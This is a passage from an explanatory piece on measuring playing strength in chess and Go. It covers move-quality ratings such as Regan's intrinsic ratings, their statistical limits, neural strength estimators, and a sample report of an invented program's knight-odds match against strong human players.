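For a more direct link, people would need to take several of the benchmarks themselves, and the result would depend on which benchmarks were chosen. Suppose people score 50 percent on both coding questions and image questions, while a model scores 64 percent on the coding questions and 36 percent on the image questions. Linking through the coding questions puts the model 100 rating points above people, while linking through the image questions puts it 100 points below. Reporting both results would be better than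 averaging them, because the 200-point difference shows how much the conversion depends on the type of task.

### Ratings from the quality of moves

A chess position can also serve as a test question, with the legal moves as possible answers. *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play* (Regan and Biswas) makes the comparison with exams explicit. The method goes back to *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011), which used an engine to evaluate the moves available in each position. Its model gives every move a probability, which falls as the move gets worse. One of the model's two parameters describes how well a player notices small differences between moves, and the other describes how reliably the player avoids poor ones.

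Regan and Haworth fitted both parameters to games between players with similar known ratings. Players rated 2700 chose the engine's top move 56 percent of the time, and players rated 1600 chose it 43 percent of the time. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, then turned the parameters into a rating:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

The average error is the expected error of a player with the fitted parameters on a standard set of positions. It is measured in pawns, and errors count for less when one side is already well ahead. An average error of 0.0689 gives a rating of 2509.

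This rating does not depend on the opponents' ratings, and 50 games provide about 1,500 decisions from which to estimate it. It is still imprecise for a single match. Viswanathan Anand's rating for his 2010 world championship match, based on 491 moves, was 2737, with a 95 percent interval from 2506 to 2969, or about 230 points either way. By comparison, an even score over 12 games, half of them drawn, determines the rating gap between two players to within about 140 points.

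Move quality is most useful when the results reveal little. If a program wins every game, the quality of its opponent's moves can still show how much extra thinking time helped the opponent. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) estimates the loss in quality at 240 points in rapid games (15+10) and 575 in blitz (3+2), each with a margin of about 25.

These averages do not fit everyone. Players usually lose about 200 rating points at 25+10, but Magnus Carlsen's rating was above his normal level when he won the 2018 world championship's rapid tiebreak at that speed. Regan's *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) rated his moves at 2945, plus or minus 190. Regan also noted that a winner's figure is often too high when the opponent puts up little resistance.

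The positions a player faces affect the measured quality of their play. In one tournament, players rated between 2000 and 2200 performed at 3235 on moves they made within ten seconds and at 1410 on moves that took at least 15 minutes. This is because easy moves take less time and long thinks are usually a sign of trouble, not because thinking made the players weaker. An opponent who creates difficult positions can therefore lower a person's measured quality, but Regan says his ratings may give the opponent too little credit for this. They would probably underrate Leela at piece odds, because it deliberately plays inferior moves to set traps.

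Rating a program on a scale fitted to people's games is even riskier. The 2012 formula can't give any player more than 3571, even for perfect moves. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) found in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* that top engines keep more pieces in contact for longer, whereas grandmasters simplify the position sooner. The same average error may therefore reflect a different level of skill in a program than in a person.

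Methods that learn directly from games can also fail for players far above the average. In *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM* (2024), a neural network estimated both players in one game at about 1460, but their actual ratings were 2922 and 3163. The average rating in its data was about 1500, and it was trained on few games by players as strong as these two.

*Strength Estimation in the Game of Go* (Neubauer, 2024) describes a network that estimates players' strength from their moves, using KataGo's internal evaluation of each position. The network predicted results about as well as Glicko-2, a rating system that uses only wins and losses. It did better for players with few earlier games, giving the actual result a typical probability of 58 percent, compared with 53 percent for Glicko-2. This could help organisers who recruit people with short playing records.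 KataGo's evaluations would be a poor basis for rating KataGo itself, though, because they would not count its misjudgements as errors.

### A model report of one result

The report below covers the invented program's slow games at knight odds:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| People | 20 invited players, average rating 2500, five games each |
| Pay | $200 per game and $100 per win |
| Preparation | One month with a copy of the program |
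| Odds and colours | Program starts without a knight; colours alternate |
| Human time | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move |
| Program | Named version, one graphics card, three seconds a move, no thinking on the opponent's time |
| Result for the program | 26 wins, 20 draws, 54 losses (36%) |
| Performance rating at knight odds | 2400; 95% interval 2333 to 2460 |
| Value of the knight | 500 to 600 points; 400 to 900 allowing for error in the weakened copies' results |
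| Estimated rating in even slow games | 2900 to 3000; 2733 to 3360 allowing for both sources of error |

The interval for the performance rating treats all 100 games as independent. One person's five games may tend to go the same way, so the organiser should also calculate an interval by resampling people rather than individual games, and publish the wider of the two.

The estimated range for even games includes Carlsen's peak rating of 2882, so this result does not show whether the program is stronger than he was. If later games put the value of the knight at 550 points, give or take 50, the range would narrow to between 2833 and 3060 without any more games against the full-strength program.
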